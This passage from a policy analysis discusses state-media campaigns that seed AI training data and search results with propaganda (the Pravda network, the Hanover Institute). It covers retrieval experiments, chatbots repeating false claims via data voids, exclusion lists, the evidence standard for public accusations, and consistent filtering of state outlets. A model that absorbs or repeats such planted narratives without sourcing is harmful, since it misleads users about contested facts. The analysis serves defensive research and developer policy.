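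A less drastic approach would be to keep some of the text and balance it. The retrieval experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that this is difficult. They asked four models who owned each of 251 disputed territories, and gave the models articles from either one claimant's state media or a pool covering all the claimants. The pool made answers more consistent across languages, but it also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, the study's measure of accuracy. The study tested retrieval with older models such as GPT-4o, so a mixed training corpus might have different effects.

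### Exclusion lists and warnings in live search

The usual proposal for live search is an exclusion list of sites that a chatbot may not fetch. GDI recommends a continually updated list but calls it a partial solution. Its own test supports that caveat, since blocking the listed sites made no measurable difference to how often Claude agreed with the false claims.

The two models GDI tested repeated contested claims about equally often, although Claude read TASS, RT and Sputnik and GDI never saw Mistral's model read any of them. Avoiding the best-known state outlets evidently didn't make Mistral's model less likely to repeat the claims, presumably because other sites carried them too.

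The models differed more in how they treated the claims. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of its answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 20%. GDI argues that reading a state outlet, even one under sanctions, need not be a problem if the answer names the source and gives the context. When state media are the only source on a subject, this has an advantage over blocking them, because readers can still learn something true, such as that only the Russian defence ministry has reported a village's capture. However, sanctions law may require more than a warning.

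Developers can also address the data voids themselves. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* proposes that search engines warn users, and chatbots that rely on search, when a query has few reliable results, and that they work with news organisations to fill the gaps in advance. Both measures would help whether a void was accidental or deliberate.

### Accusations, sanctions and the standard of proof

A government or researcher needs evidence of intent to name someone as responsible. Writing that a state "is poisoning AI models" is a claim about its purpose, and evidence that its articles are in Common Crawl doesn't support that claim. Sanctions depend on intent less directly. They require evidence of what a person did and for whom, and evidence of an aim to corrupt AI models only if that is the stated reason. The EU's reasons for sanctioning TigerWeb didn't mention AI, so the Council didn't have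 to establish that aim.

How sure an accuser should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that an accusation is true, F the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of staying silent about a real campaign. Making the accusation is worthwhile if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If a false accusation would do four times as much harm as a missed campaign, the probability of a campaign must be above 80% to justify accusing anyone. In the invented example, 84% would be enough, but the sceptic's 52% would not. A mistaken private inquiry to the company that hosts the sites might do only a ninth as much harm as a missed campaign. The threshold would then be 10%, so even the 24% from the unusable pages would justify asking.

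Official terms for probabilities can help here, such as the British government's scale, cited by Smith and colleagues, on which 80–90% is "highly likely" and 25–35% is "unlikely". Reporting the 24% as "may be targeting AI" would be literally correct, but many readers would take it for a finding. Smith and colleagues also link responses to the degree of state involvement. A campaign that a government has only shaped might merit a diplomatic protest, while one that it runs itself could justify sanctions or legal action.

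False accusations can do several kinds of harm. The people accused may sue, and Smith and colleagues expect organisations connected to Russia's influence apparatus to do so more often. A private citizen can suffer for a sincere opinion. Propagandists may benefit, because, as *LLMs grooming or data voids?* points out, Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. The same study cites research linking alarm about disinformation to lower trust in the media and more support for repressive policies. Australia's public broadcaster reported that a Pravda site was trying to poison chatbots before the 2025 federal election. UTS (2025), an Australian university, later published an article on whether the fear of Russia "grooming" AI was a moral panic.

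Missing a campaign also does harm, and the harm lasts longer when the text has gone into training, because blocking its source doesn't change the finished model. Waiting for certainty is therefore more dangerous with training data. The sensible response is to filter early, which a developer can do quietly and reverse for the next model, whereas a public accusation is hard to withdraw.

### One standard for every state

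A rule against state influence is hard to defend if it applies only to unfriendly states. Israel's work with Clock Tower and with the firm behind the Hanover Institute is among the best-documented cases of any government deliberately influencing AI models. Orr Bueno (2026), in *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*, calls the institute the clearest example of a wider shift towards influencing the systems that tell people what is true. Analysts should apply the same standard of evidence to Israel as to Russia, whether they would make an accusation based on 124 unsigned reports in nine days or would first want to see a contract.

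A developer can treat state outlets differently and still be fair, as long as the same test applies to all of them. Editorial control is a better test than ownership, because excluding all state media would remove the BBC and the public broadcasters that supply 6.8% of the web text in Māori. State Media Monitor asks the same questions about funding, governance and editorial control everywhere, and sorts outlets into seven levels, from "state controlled" to "independent public".

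Applying that test consistently gives results that some Western developers may not like. In the data from Li and colleagues, controlled outlets account for all of South Africa's English-language state-media pages and 85.5% of Spain's, though both countries are democracies. A developer who excluded controlled outlets from a Uyghur corpus could remove Radio Free Asia's reporting along with that of Chinese state media.

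TildeOpen's topic filter doesn't fully meet the standard either. The developers applied it only to Russian, reasoning that the other languages in the corpus come from places where people can express a range of views. But state media make up a larger share of web text in Serbian (5.1% in Cyrillic script and 7.0% in Latin) and Turkish (3.4%) than in Russian (1.0%). Controlled outlets produce more than 95% of the Serbian state-media pages and most of the Turkish ones. These figures don't measure censorship, and a 15-year prison sentence for opposing a war is a good reason to be especially suspicious of Russian text. A consistent developer would still check which opinions the law punishes and how much independent text remains for each language, and would publish the findings so that others could check whether only Russian needed the filter.
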